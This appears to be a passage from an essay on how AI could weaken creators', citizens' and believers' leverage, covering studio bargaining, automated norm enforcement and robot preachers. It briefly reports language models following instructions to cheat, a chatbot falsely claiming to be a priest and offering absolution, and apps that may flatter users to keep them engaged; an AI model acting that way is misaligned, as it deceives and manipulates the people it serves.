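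*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, extends the argument to companies. Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after people who bring in money or could threaten their power. Technology firms have offered staff free meals and laundry because they badly needed programmers, and a firm that could run on AI would have no reason to do so. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil runs out, so rulers have some reason to develop the rest of the economy, and they still need people to staff the army and the ministries. AI could keep improving and replace those people too.

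Their most useful example is a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share more when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine answer that rulers can take such concessions back, and that with AI surveillance and armed drones they may have no revolt to fear. (Their example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is weaker. They stress its $24 trillion in untapped minerals, but minerals still in the ground pay nobody.)

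Norway largely escaped the problem because it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Andersen and Ross cite other research in which oil keeps autocracies from becoming democracies but has no average effect on existing democracies. If culture works the same way, creators should try to win rights before machines can do their work, because they may have little to bargain with afterwards.

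### A studio, a publisher, a platform and a university

The theory carries over to cultural institutions roughly as follows.

| Institution | In place of oil | In place of tax | In place of citizens | In place of representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film studio | Income from machine-made films | Scripts and performances | Writers, actors and crews | Union contracts |
| Publisher | Income from machine-written books | Manuscripts | Authors | Contract terms and the freedom to take a book elsewhere |
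| Platform | Advertising and subscription income from machine-made items | Uploads | People who upload | A say over ranking, pay and removals |
| University | Fees and grants for machine teaching and research | Human teaching and research | Academic staff | Senates, tenure and academic freedom |

The comparison fits the studio best, because its workers belong to unions and can all stop work at once. It fits the video platform less well, because the people who upload to it have hardly any representation to lose.

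Some cultural institutions had rents long before AI. Malik argues in *Rethinking the Rentier Curse* that research on the Middle East overstates the role of oil and should also count income such as foreign aid and remittances. Similarly, a studio earns money from films whose makers are dead, and a rich university earns money from its endowment. AI would increase this independence from living creators, possibly by a lot.

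Audiences have no exact counterpart in the table. They resemble the foreigners who buy a country's oil, because they pay but have no vote, but audiences also live with the culture they buy. A studio could therefore keep its audience satisfied after its writers had lost all influence, and the audience might still be worse off if the writers had been the ones objecting to harmful films.

Who owns the AI also matters. Andersen and Ross argue that oil strengthened governments only after those governments took the profits from foreign companies. A studio that rents its AI from another firm may be like an oil state in the 1950s, before it took those profits. Drago and Laine expect AI companies to become the new rentiers, collecting money from every business that replaces its workers. The studio would then shift some of its dependence from its writers to its AI supplier.

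### What a strike costs

Suppose a studio earns 100 a year and a writers' strike would cost it 80. If AI can replace three quarters of the lost work, the studio recovers 60 and the strike costs it 20. The writers still contribute as much in normal times, but their threat to strike is a quarter as large.

To see how this might affect pay, suppose the writers could earn 10 elsewhere, and that the two sides split equally whatever they gain by reaching an agreement. If a strike costs the studio *L* and the writers could earn *u* elsewhere, the total gain from agreeing is *L* − *u*. The writers get *u* plus half of this gain, so their pay is

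*w* = (*L* + *u*) / 2

This holds as long as *L* is greater than *u*. Otherwise the two sides have nothing to gain from a contract.

| Situation | Cost of a strike to the studio | Writers' pay |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80 | 45 |
| AI replaces three quarters of the lost work for free | 20 | 15 |
| The same AI costs 15 to run | 35 | 22.5 |
| The AI is free, but audiences reject half of its work | 50 | 30 |

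Writers therefore benefit when AI is expensive and, in this example, benefit even more when audiences refuse to watch its work. The numbers are invented, and real negotiators rarely split the gains so neatly. The model also covers only pay, and writers with bargaining power may use it to get more money without ever mentioning how their films affect viewers. Still, a studio that can ignore writers' demands over pay can presumably also ignore their objections to a script.

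### Hollywood in 2023 and 2026

Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, from May to September, and its actors for 118 days, from July to November. AI could probably replace very little of their work at the time. The studios held out for months partly by relying on older substitutes, such as reruns and finished films they had not yet released.

Both unions used some of their power to limit what they could later lose to AI. Under the writers' new contract, companies could not treat AI as a writer or require writers to use it. Under the actors' contract, companies generally needed an actor's consent to use a digital replica and had to pay for it. Like Norway's institutions, these rules were in place before the new wealth arrived. But they bound only the companies that signed the contracts, and they lasted only until 1 May 2026 for writers and 30 June 2026 for actors.

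The talks of 2026 were a harder test, because AI systems had become far more capable by then. In the model, writers' pay falls by two thirds as the share of their work that AI can replace rises from zero to three quarters. Nobody has a reliable figure for the real share, which must be much higher for a rough outline than for a finished film. Changes in the limits on AI from one contract to the next, and what each side gives up in exchange, are better evidence of the unions' strength than whether they strike, since a union may settle early because the studios fear it or because it knows it would lose.

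### Paying audiences

Oil buyers don't usually care who lives near the well, but many music listeners say they care whether a person made a song. If listeners act on this, creators keep some of their power. Audiences also have power of their own, because they can stop paying. That power is greatest where the people who use an institution also fund it directly, as when a congregation pays its clergy, and smaller where advertisers pay.

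This protection could weaken if people have less money to spend. Beblawi points out that rent from inside a country cannot last without a productive economy to pay it, so he reserves the term "rentier economy" for countries that live on rent from abroad. A studio's income is closer to the domestic kind, because it comes from viewers who mostly live on wages. If viewers lost those wages to AI, studios would lose customers. All studios would have a reason to prevent this, but no single studio could do much to keep its viewers in work.

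Drago and Laine go further and suggest that much of the economy could eventually run in loops without human consumers. This seems remote for films and songs, although bots have already earned royalties by playing machine-made music. A nearer risk is that a wealthy owner or a state pays for culture to influence people. The institution producing it would still want an audience but would not depend on that audience for money.

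### Work to train on

Unlike an oil field, which no one has to refill, AI systems learn from human work, so creators could withhold new work unless they get payment or some control. The sameness of AI-written stories and the weaker results from AI-written hotel reviews suggest that models need what people add.

Creators cannot take back the work that models have already learned from, so they can bargain only over new work. Each of them also contributes very little. Suppose a model would lose 10% of its value if a million writers withheld their new work, and each writer accounted for an equal share of the loss. One writer who withdrew would lower the model's value by one ten-millionth, and no company would negotiate over that. Writers need a union, a publisher or a law to combine their claims. The Hollywood writers' 2023 contract did not settle whether companies could use members' scripts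 for training, but the union reserved the right to argue that they could not.

AI may also come to need less human work. AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because the rules of Go determine who wins. No rule determines whether a film is good, but viewers' ratings and viewing times can serve as a rough score, and viewers provide these for free. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI-generated works to keep entering training data. AI companies might then depend on audiences to learn what people like, and much less on creators. They would still need people to report new experiences, but a news service or the public could supply some of those reports.

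### Competition

Rival studios can compete for a writer, and in the strike model a rival's offer raises *u*, the amount the writers could earn elsewhere. An oil state has little reason to compete for citizens whose taxes it doesn't need. Even when selling oil, the main exporters worked together to raise prices through OPEC, their joint organisation.

This helps less if every studio has similar AI, because then none of them needs the writers much. If *u* falls from 10 to 2 in the example where AI replaces three quarters of the work, the writers' pay falls from 15 to 11. Competition can also force a reluctant studio to cut its writers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that insist on close human oversight may lose out to those that don't, and a studio that pays for human scripts could have the same problem unless viewers will pay extra for them.

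The most hopeful difference from oil is that creators can use AI too. Few citizens of an oil state can drill their own well, but a group of writers may soon be able to make a film without a studio. Suppose the film would earn them 30. The studio would lose only 20 without them, so it would pay them at most 20, and they would do better to leave. But they would still have to reach viewers, probably through one of a few large platforms. Other people could make films just as cheaply, so a platform would have plenty to show if these writers withdrew theirs.

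## Social norms when machines do the enforcing

Unlike a studio or platform, a social norm has no owner who might be able to replace the people it relies on. It lasts because people follow it and punish those who don't, and until recently only people could do either. Machines can now do some of the enforcement, so a norm might survive after most people have stopped believing in it.

### What a social norm is

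In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people know exists, know when to apply, and prefer to follow if two conditions are met. They must expect enough other people to follow it, which she calls an empirical expectation, and they must think enough other people believe they ought to follow it, which she calls a normative expectation.

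Brushing one's teeth is therefore a habit and not a norm, because people would do it whatever their neighbours did. Driving on the right depends on what others do, but Bicchieri calls it a convention, since nobody gains by being the only one to drive on the left. Norms are for situations in which everyone could do well by cooperating but each person is tempted to cheat. Someone who expects others to cheat usually goes back to looking after herself.

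People can believe in a norm that nobody seems to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who reported that starving hunters among the Ik hunted alone to avoid sharing their catch. They probably would not have done so if they had thought the duty to share no longer applied.

The penalties for breaking a norm are informal and range from gossip to exclusion. Bicchieri argues that people often comply without thinking, and not only because they fear these penalties or have absorbed the rule as a personal value. So a norm can outlast its enforcers for a while, but people who are tempted to break it do think about the consequences.

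### Who pays to punish

Punishing people is unpleasant and sometimes risky, so it is not obvious why anyone does it. *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a 2002 paper by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, reports the best-known experiment on this question. Players in groups of four each received 20 units of money and decided how much to put into a common pool, which the experimenters increased and shared equally among them. Everyone did well if everyone contributed, but each player did better by holding back. In some rounds, players could also give up one unit of their own to take three from someone who had contributed little.

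Fehr and Gächter had people play six rounds of a public goods game without punishment and six with it. Sigmund (2007) reports that contributions in such games fall when players cannot punish each other, and quickly rise to almost 100% when they can. This happens even if the groups change every round and players know they will never meet again, so when punishment makes someone contribute more, the benefit goes to strangers rather than to the punisher. Fehr and Gächter thought anger was the main motive for punishing.

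In daily life, however, many breaches don't hurt anyone in particular. Never voting is one example, so a norm of voting needs bystanders to enforce it. In 2004, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested whether bystanders would punish. One player had 100 points and could give up to half of them to a second player, who had none. A third player had 50 points and could spend them to punish the first, removing three points for each one spent. The instructions never used the word "punish", and the players were anonymous.

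At each transfer level below half, about 60% of the 22 third parties punished the first player. When the first player gave nothing, the third parties spent an average of 14 points on punishment, which reduced that player's total by 42. Punishment took away about 8.4 of every ten points the first player kept back, so giving less still left that player slightly better off.

Fehr and Fischbacher also compared bystanders with victims. In this game, two players could each keep ten points or send them to the other, who would receive thirty. A player who cheated by keeping the points while the other sent theirs ended up ten points better off than if both had sent them. Victims spent an average of 8.40 points on punishing a cheat, which took away 25.2 points. Bystanders spent 3.09, which took away 9.27, less than the cheat had gained. Carpenter and Matthews, in *Norm Enforcement*, point out that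 bystanders may have failed to deter cheats only because each cheat faced a single bystander.

Two bystanders would probably have been enough to make cheating unprofitable. Bystanders also took about 1.8 points from cooperators, so a single bystander reduced the ten-point advantage of cheating by roughly 7.5 points. A second who punished as much would have turned the advantage into a loss of about five points. This assumes that each would still punish when someone else might do it, and real bystanders often hope that someone else will.

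Players who had cooperated spent 3.65 points on punishing a cheat who had exploited a partner, while players who had also cheated spent 1.93. The statistical support for this difference is weak, but if it is real, enforcement should fade as people stop following a norm.

All of these experiments involved small sums, and most of the participants were students. They are good evidence that many people will pay to enforce a norm, but weaker evidence that people would do so if they had to keep living near those they punish.

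### Punishment can support almost any rule

Boyd and Richerson showed in 1992 that nothing about punishment guarantees that people will enforce only good norms. The title of their paper says that punishment allows the evolution of cooperation "(or anything else)" in sizable groups.

They modelled groups whose members could cooperate or not, and then punish one another. In simplified form, if *m* people punish each breach, every punisher costs the offender *p*, and following the rule costs *c*, then people do better by complying whenever

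*m* × *p* > *c*

This condition does not include the rule's benefit to the group. A rule that everyone wear a painful hat is as stable as a rule that everyone help fight fires, if the two are equally burdensome to follow and people punish violations equally.

Punishing others also leaves the punisher worse off, so each person would prefer to leave it to someone else. Boyd and Richerson's solution is a moralistic strategy, whose followers punish rule-breakers, anyone who fails to punish rule-breakers, and anyone who fails to punish those non-punishers. Once such a strategy is common, almost any behaviour that leaves the individual worse off can last, whether it helps the group, harms it or has no effect on it.

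In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, players could contribute to a project that lost money for both the contributor and the group. They contributed more when others could punish them, which left their groups worse off. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a public goods game with 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places, people punished those who gave a lot as severely as those who gave little.

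Human enforcement therefore does not make a norm good. Any protection it offers must come from its need for many willing people.

### Five neighbours and a camera

Suppose the residents of a street disapprove of hanging washing in front gardens. One resident would save 9 a month by drying her clothes there instead of paying for a dryer. Each neighbour who objects withholds small favours worth 2 to her. She keeps her washing indoors if five neighbours are willing to do this, because she would lose 10, but hangs it out if only three are, because she would lose 6. The residents' association then installs a camera that fines anyone 10 a month for having washing on display.

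| Neighbours willing to object | Monthly cost of a breach without the camera | Monthly cost with the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 10 (norm holds) | 20 (norm holds) |
| Four | 8 (norm fails) | 18 (norm holds) |
| Three | 6 (norm fails) | 16 (norm holds) |
| None | 0 (norm fails) | 10 (norm holds) |

If there is no camera, the norm can end without anyone deciding to end it. If one of five objectors changes her mind, somebody will hang out washing. The other four then see that people no longer follow the rule, and some may stop objecting too. With the camera, the rule continues until the association votes to remove it. Removing a rule may be easy on one street but much harder on a platform whose users have no vote.

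If the camera spots only 80% of breaches, the expected fine is 8 and washing will appear. But the association can fix this by raising the fine to 12, which is much easier than persuading another neighbour to be unfriendly to offenders.

By Bicchieri's definition, a resident who complies with a ban on hanging out washing only to avoid the fine is no longer following a social norm. But newcomers who see no washing on the street may assume that everyone disapproves of hanging it there, so the camera could make that disapproval seem to persist even when no resident still feels it.

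Even without machines, people misjudge how many others support a norm, and this is the main reason to doubt that human enforcement stops soon after people stop believing in the norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords were. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Each person conforms, and may even punish others, because she thinks everyone else believes in the rule. People who change their minds can't safely act on it until they learn that others have too. The encyclopedia also notes Bicchieri's later point that corruption can persist even when it brings a society close to collapse.

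### The end of foot-binding

Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for roughly a thousand years. A mother or another older woman bent a young girl's toes under the sole and wrapped the foot tightly to keep it tiny, which left many women in pain and barely able to walk. Manchu emperors banned the practice in the seventeenth century, but families ignored them. In the early twentieth century, footbinding disappeared from much of the country within about a generation.

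The political scientist Gerry Mackie explained both facts in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996). Parents believed a daughter with natural feet could not make a decent marriage. As long as other families thought the same, no family could safely stop alone, even if every family would have liked to.

Reformers told people that women elsewhere had natural feet and still found husbands, and they explained the harm that footbinding did. They also organised associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise guaranteed a supply of husbands for other members' daughters. As the associations grew, joining became less risky. Mackie cites figures from Tinghsien, a rural area south of Beijing, where the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero by 1919.

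Mackie's account suggests that dependence on people offers some protection. Mothers, matchmakers and future parents-in-law had enforced the custom, and it collapsed once enough of them learned that others would stop too. The pledges succeeded where the emperor's orders had failed because they changed what families expected of one another.

Not everyone accepts this explanation. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argue in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017) that binding kept girls sitting still at spinning and other handwork, and that families gave it up when factory-made cloth destroyed the value of that work. Governments after the revolution of 1911 also campaigned against the custom. If Bossen and Gates are right, changes of belief mattered less than the loss of income. Under either explanation, the custom depended on mothers to bind their daughters' feet and ended when they stopped, though this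 came centuries too late for most of the women it harmed.

Suppose these families had found brides through matchmaking software that ranked girls with bound feet higher because past grooms had chosen them. Parents could still have made their pledges, but the software would have kept recommending girls with bound feet to everyone else. The reformers would have had to persuade the software's owner as well, or get a great many families to stop using it at the same time.

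### How much enforcement machines do now

Online platforms have automated enforcement furthest. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires them to submit a reason to a public database each time they remove or restrict something. *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2025), by Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci, analysed the 353 million records from the eight largest social media platforms in the first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day. If a moderator could settle one case a minute for eight hours a day, the platforms would have needed about 7,400 moderators working every day just for the posts they acted on, not counting posts that turned out to be harmless.

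Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs studied 156 million of these records from 2023 and found that platforms used automation to detect and decide most cases. X was the exception, reporting no automation. TikTok took over 350 times as many decisions per user as X did. In 2025 TikTok said that automation identified and removed more than 85% of the content it took down for breaking its rules.

The platforms supply this information themselves, and Trujillo and colleagues found that much of it was inconsistent, with X's records the worst. The exact share of automated decisions is therefore uncertain, though nobody seriously doubts that it is large. Most of the decisions enforce a company's written rules rather than norms in Bicchieri's sense, but removals can also shape norms because users learn what is acceptable partly from what they see.

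People still have a part when users appeal, because the Act does not let platforms decide complaints solely by automated means. This brings in human judgement only for users who complain, and a reviewer who works for the platform has to apply the platform's rules. Eighteenth-century English juries had more freedom. Theft of goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, so juries that thought hanging too harsh valued the goods at 39 shillings.

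Community Notes on X divide the work differently. Users write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate them. In July 2025 X began to let AI systems write notes too, while leaving the ratings to people. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. To test for this, X's software predicts each rating as

Rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

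Here *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale that usually resembles the political left and right. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's appeal across that divide, and X generally publishes a note when *i*ₙ reaches 0.40.

For example, suppose *μ* and *i*ᵤ add up to 0.2 for everyone, and half the raters are at −1 and half at +1. If all of them give a note 0.7, then *i*ₙ is 0.5 and the note appears. If one side gives it 1 and the other gives it 0, *i*ₙ is only 0.3 and the note stays hidden, however enthusiastic its supporters are. (X's software also pulls estimates towards zero when there are few ratings, which this example ignores.)

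This system keeps some of the protection the five neighbours provided. An AI system can write a million notes, but people on both sides must still agree with a note before it appears. The drawback is that most notes never appear. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined about 1.76 million notes from 2021 to early 2025 and found that X had published fewer than 10% of them. If AI writers flood the system, raters may not keep up, and X might be tempted to automate the ratings too.

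### What people think of machine enforcers

People do not seem to object to machine enforcement as such. In *Supernotes* (2025), Soham De and colleagues had a language model combine several Community Notes into one. When people had to choose, they preferred the combined note to the best existing one 75.2% of the time. But they were judging the quality of a correction, and they might feel differently about a machine that banned them.

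In 2022, Christina Pan and colleagues showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and varied who had supposedly made them. People considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries of users, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it. If this still holds, people may readily accept an automated enforcer while they agree with the norms it enforces, and object only after their beliefs have changed and enforcement no longer depends on their help.

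Machines may also be more obedient enforcers than people. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) reported that language models usually followed instructions to cheat, whereas most human agents refused even though obeying would have earned them money. The study tested cheating, not punishment, and the models complied less when safeguards explicitly forbade the cheating. Still, the result is some evidence that replacing human enforcers would remove people who might have refused.

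### Conventions that AI agents form

AI agents can also develop shared practices among themselves. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli put copies of a language model into groups of 24 to 200. In each round the researchers paired two copies at random, and each copy picked a name from a list. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they did not. Each copy had a record of only its own recent rounds and no information about the wider group.

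The groups nevertheless settled on a single name. Some groups also favoured particular names even when individual copies had shown no preference, so testing one copy would not have revealed the group's bias. A minority of copies that always chose a different name could convert the rest if it was large enough, and the size needed varied widely between models.

Bicchieri would call these conventions rather than social norms, because no copy had anything to gain by breaking them. The copies also didn't punish each other for doing so. The models are old, and choosing names from a list is far simpler than anything people would ask agents to do. But agents that bargain for their users could conceivably settle on their own standard for a fair price or an acceptable delay. A customer who disliked that standard could not end it by changing her mind, because it would not depend on what she believed.

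### Why people might still prefer the machine

Human enforcers are often unfair. Some of the people Herrmann and colleagues studied punished generosity, which a machine with a sensible rule would not do. People also retaliate. At first, the players in *I Dare You to Punish Me* who had contributed to a common pool spent the most on punishing those who had not. In later rounds of punishment, contributions no longer explained how much players spent on punishment, and earlier provocations mattered more. An automated fine gives the offender no neighbour to take revenge on, although she may still suspect that somebody reported her.

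Machines could also protect people whose neighbours are too weak or frightened to defend them. On the street with the washing, a wealthy resident who needs few favours might lose only 0.5 for each neighbour who objects. Even with ten objectors, he would lose 5, less than the 9 he gains by breaking the rule. The neighbours can therefore control the poor but not the rich, while the camera fines both. The same arithmetic applies to more serious cases, such as a landlord who harasses his tenants.

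Consistent enforcement is a benefit only if the rule is good and the machine applies it accurately. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that software for detecting offensive language was up to twice as likely to flag tweets by African Americans as tweets by others. Biased software affects everyone who uses the platform, far more people than one prejudiced neighbour could. Today's systems may do better, but people they treat unfairly still need a way to find out and complain.

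The residents could keep the camera and still let the norm lapse if the fine of 10 applied only when at least five of nine randomly selected residents approved it in a secret vote. If 80% of residents believe in the rule, the panel approves a fine about 98% of the time, so the expected fine for a breach is 9.8 and residents follow the rule. If only 60% believe in it, the panel approves about 73% of the time, the expected fine falls to 7.3, and residents start hanging washing in their gardens. The rule fails once support drops below about 70%.

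A secret vote also helps with pluralistic ignorance, because a resident can stop supporting the rule without first finding out whether others have. Voting would be too slow for 3.5 million decisions a day, but a platform could send a sample of cases to such panels and suspend any rule they repeatedly refused to apply. The panels would not protect anyone from a majority that wanted to persecute them, so residents would also need rights that no panel could vote away.

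## Religion and the need for believers who practise

Religion needs human participation more than art or the enforcement of norms does. A camera can enforce a norm that people no longer believe in, and a recorded lullaby can soothe a baby even if nobody remembers who wrote it. But a religion that only machines practised would hardly be a religion. Many religious acts count only if the right people perform them. A Catholic confession needs a priest, for example, and some Jewish prayers need a minyan, a quorum of ten adults.

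Religions have sometimes used machines. Tibetan Buddhists have long used wind and water to turn prayer wheels, which are cylinders filled with written mantras. But people build the wheels because they think turning them does some good. If nobody thought so, a wheel in a stream would keep turning but would not be part of anyone's religion.

### Why people believe a teacher

Gods are easy to remember, partly because they are mildly counterintuitive, but people can remember a god without worshipping it. Millions know stories about Zeus, and hardly any of them pray to him. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offered an explanation in a 2009 paper. People can easily say things they don't believe, so those who learn from others risk being misled. They can protect themselves by watching for actions that would be a sacrifice for a teacher who didn't believe what he taught. Henrich called these actions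 credibility-enhancing displays. A man who says that blue mushrooms are safe is more convincing once he has eaten one. Fasting, celibacy and martyrdom can make a religion more convincing in the same way.

Henrich's mathematical model showed that beliefs and costly practices can keep each other going. Adults' sacrifices persuade children to believe, and the children then make sacrifices that persuade the next generation. A rough sketch conveys the logic. Let *q* be the share of a child's teachers who practise, *k* the strength of their example, and *c* the extent to which the cost of the practice puts people off. The practice spreads if

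*k* × *q* > *c*

Suppose that *k* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1. The practice then spreads if more than a third of teachers follow it and dies out if fewer do. If 60% follow it, it spreads. But if machines that cannot sacrifice anything take over more than about 44% of the teaching, the practice declines, even though the remaining human teachers are as devout as before. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out what children learn from friends and books.

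Surveys have found that people who saw more of these displays as children are more likely to be religious as adults. This is weak evidence that the displays made them religious, because devout parents also take their children to services and pressure them to stay. More fundamentally, a display shows only that a teacher is sincere. A martyr may have died for a false or harmful belief, so religions that spread in this way need not be good for their followers.

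### Demands that keep out free riders

Demanding practices may also hold a group together. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, treats a religion as a club whose members benefit when others take part wholeheartedly. Singing, mutual aid and friendship are better in a committed congregation, but these benefits attract free riders who contribute little. A church can't easily measure commitment, but it can ban alcohol or require unusual clothing. Such rules deter half-interested people and make life outside the group less rewarding for those who stay. Iannaccone concludes that rational members may be better off with restrictions that seem pointless.

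Oxford University Press (2013) describes a public goods game that tested this idea without religion. Players could choose between groups, and in "high sacrifice" groups each dollar a player kept instead of contributing was worth only 55 cents. To see why anyone would join one, suppose four players have $10 each, and contributions double and are then shared equally.

| What happens | Payoff in an ordinary group | Payoff in a high-sacrifice group |
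|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes everything | $20 each | $20 each |
| One player keeps everything | $25 for that player | $20.50 for that player |
| Nobody contributes | $10 each | $5.50 each |

The sacrifice costs nothing if everyone contributes, and it cuts the gain from cheating from $5 to 50 cents. In the experiment, free riders tended to avoid the high-sacrifice groups, and players who joined them had more reason to contribute.

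The theory fits converts better than people born into a religion. A child raised in a strict sect has not been screened, and according to later work on the model, older and larger churches relax their demands because they depend on parents to pass the faith on. Birth rates also matter. In 2001 the sociologists Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde attributed about three quarters of the shift from mainline to conservative Protestant churches in America to conservative Protestant women having more children and having them earlier.

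What benefits a religious group may also harm everyone else. The Berkley Center at Georgetown University says that religious groups can keep people sober and restrain violence, but that disciplined groups can also harm society. They can harm their own members too. A woman who has given up her career and outside friends for a sect has little to go back to, so the rules she follows to prove her commitment also make it harder for her to leave if the sect treats her badly.

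### How long communes last

Communes are a useful test because they need their members' work and often fail. In 2000 the anthropologist Richard Sosis compared 200 American communes, mostly from the nineteenth century, and found that religious ones were up to four times as likely as secular ones to survive any given year. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, then collected data on the rules and rituals of 83 communes. The religious communes demanded more of their members than the secular ones did, and the more demanding religious communes tended to last longer. Among secular communes, stricter demands made no clear difference. This is hard to explain if sacrifices work only by screening out free riders, since giving up meat or alcohol should do that whether or not a god requires it.

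An earlier study by Stephan and Stephan of 143 communes found that 63% of religious communes lasted ten years, compared with 17% of secular ones. If the annual risk of failure was constant, about 4.5% of religious communes and 16% of secular ones failed each year.

Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, object that most such studies compared religious and secular communes but ignored their other differences. They followed 454 modern American communes from 1995 to 2000 and accounted for factors such as size, land ownership and leadership. Religion had no significant direct effect on survival. Communes were more likely to survive if they were larger, were older or owned their land.

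This challenge is serious but not conclusive. The data came from a voluntary directory that left out monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, a strict Christian group, so the most demanding religious communities were largely missing. The analysis also adjusted for shared meals and shared income, which would hide part of religion's effect if religion helps communes by getting people to eat together and pool their money. Five years is also a short time. As Bader and colleagues say, survival is not the same as success, and a commune can last for decades while making its members miserable.

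Sosis and the economist Bradley Ruffle paired members of the same Israeli kibbutz and let each take money from a shared envelope, where whatever they left would grow. On religious kibbutzim, men took less than women, and men who often attended synagogue took less still. Secular kibbutzim showed no such difference between the sexes. Men on religious kibbutzim, unlike women, are expected to pray together three times a day. The result suggests that praying together matters as well as believing, though the men who attend most may have been more cooperative to begin with.

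### Robot preachers

If people want to see that a preacher believes what they preach, a robot should be at a disadvantage. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) reports three studies that tested this.

The first study took place at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar gives a 25-minute sermon on the Heart Sutra. The researchers paid 398 visitors 1,000 yen each to complete a survey and invited them to donate some of it to the temple. Of those who had seen Mindar, 68% gave something, compared with 80% of those who had heard a human preacher. Visitors rated the human 3.51 out of 5 for credibility and the robot 3.12. The difference in giving was large among people who thought human preachers very credible, and close to zero among those who didn't.

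But the visitors chose which building to enter, and the two preachers gave different sermons. In Mindar's audience, 39% believed in God, compared with 62% of the other audience. The result held after adjusting for belief in God and earlier donations, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

The second study was better controlled. At a Taoist temple in Singapore, a robot preached on some randomly chosen days and a priest on others, using the same passages from the *Tao Te Ching*. Of the 239 participants, those who heard the robot gave about 27% less than those who heard the priest, were less willing to hand out flyers, and were slightly less willing to share the sermon's message. They also found both the robot and the temple that used it less credible. However, the study lasted only two weeks, so a few unusual days could have affected the result.

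In the third study, 274 American Christians read a sermon written by one of the researchers. Some were told that a preacher wrote it and others that an AI program did. The AI group rated the author's credibility 4.40 out of 10, compared with 7.55 in the preacher group. When participants imagined hearing the sermon at their own church, their expected commitment was 5.41 in the AI group and 6.41 in the preacher group. Because everyone read the same words, the differences must have come from who they thought wrote them. But people's guesses about how they would feel in church are weaker evidence than donations.

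Jackson and colleagues think people find robots less credible because they doubt that robots have minds. A robot can't fast or give up marriage for its faith. That explanation is plausible, but the preacher's likability also accounted for part of the effect in the third study. That study predates the release of ChatGPT, and people who now talk to chatbots every day may react differently. All three studies measured the effect of a single sermon, so they don't show what would happen to a congregation that heard a robot every week.

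### What clergy and believers now do

Most clergy who use AI use it where their congregations don't see it. In a 2025 survey of American church leaders by the network Exponential and its partners, about six in ten said they used AI at least weekly, although those who responded may be unusually keen on the technology. A minister who gets help with a sermon can still visit the sick and sit with the dying, which may do more for her credibility than her writing. But if congregations react to AI authorship as the American Christians did, she has a reason to keep quiet about the help, and they may trust her less if they find out.

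Believers are divided about AI advice. When the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 Americans in June 2025, 73% said AI should play no role at all in advising people about their faith in God. Later that year, the research firm Barna found that about three in ten American adults considered spiritual advice from AI as trustworthy as advice from a pastor. By then people had downloaded one app, Bible Chat, more than 30 million times, though downloads are a poor measure of regular use.

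An app can be better than a pastor in some ways. It is available at three in the morning, and a teenager can ask it about doubts she wouldn't dare mention at church. But it can't notice that she has stopped attending services, and it may learn to tell her whatever keeps her using it.

### Which acts need a person

Religious authorities mostly accept AI as a tool for study but reject it for acts that involve faith, obligation or authority. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025) treats AI as a product of human intelligence that has no body, relationships or moral responsibility. It warns that AI could be more seductive than traditional idols because it can speak, or seem to. In September 2025 Pope Leo XIV said he had refused to authorise an AI version of himself that would answer people's questions. In February 2026 he urged the priests of Rome not to prepare homilies with AI, arguing that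 a true homily shares faith and AI has none. The pope's claim about what preaching is resembles Henrich's argument, although Henrich was explaining why preaching works.

The rule is stricter for sacraments. Catholic law allows only a priest to give absolution, however good a chatbot's advice may be. In 2024 the American group Catholic Answers released a chatbot called Father Justin, which claimed to be a real priest and offered a user absolution. Within days the group changed the character to a layman called Justin.

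In the early eighteenth century, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi asked whether a golem, an artificial man made by mystical means, could count towards a minyan, the ten men required for communal prayer. He concluded that it could not. The Talmud relates that Rabbi Zeira returned such a creature to dust, and Ashkenazi reasoned that Zeira would not have destroyed it if it could have been the tenth man. On this view, a machine might recite the whole service perfectly and still not be one of the people who have a duty to say it.

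Muslim authorities have concentrated on legal advice. In August 2025 Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, which issues religious rulings, hosted a conference in Cairo on the mufti in the age of AI. Its leaders accept that software can help a mufti search texts, but insist that a qualified person issue the ruling, because that person has to understand the questioner's circumstances and take responsibility for the result.

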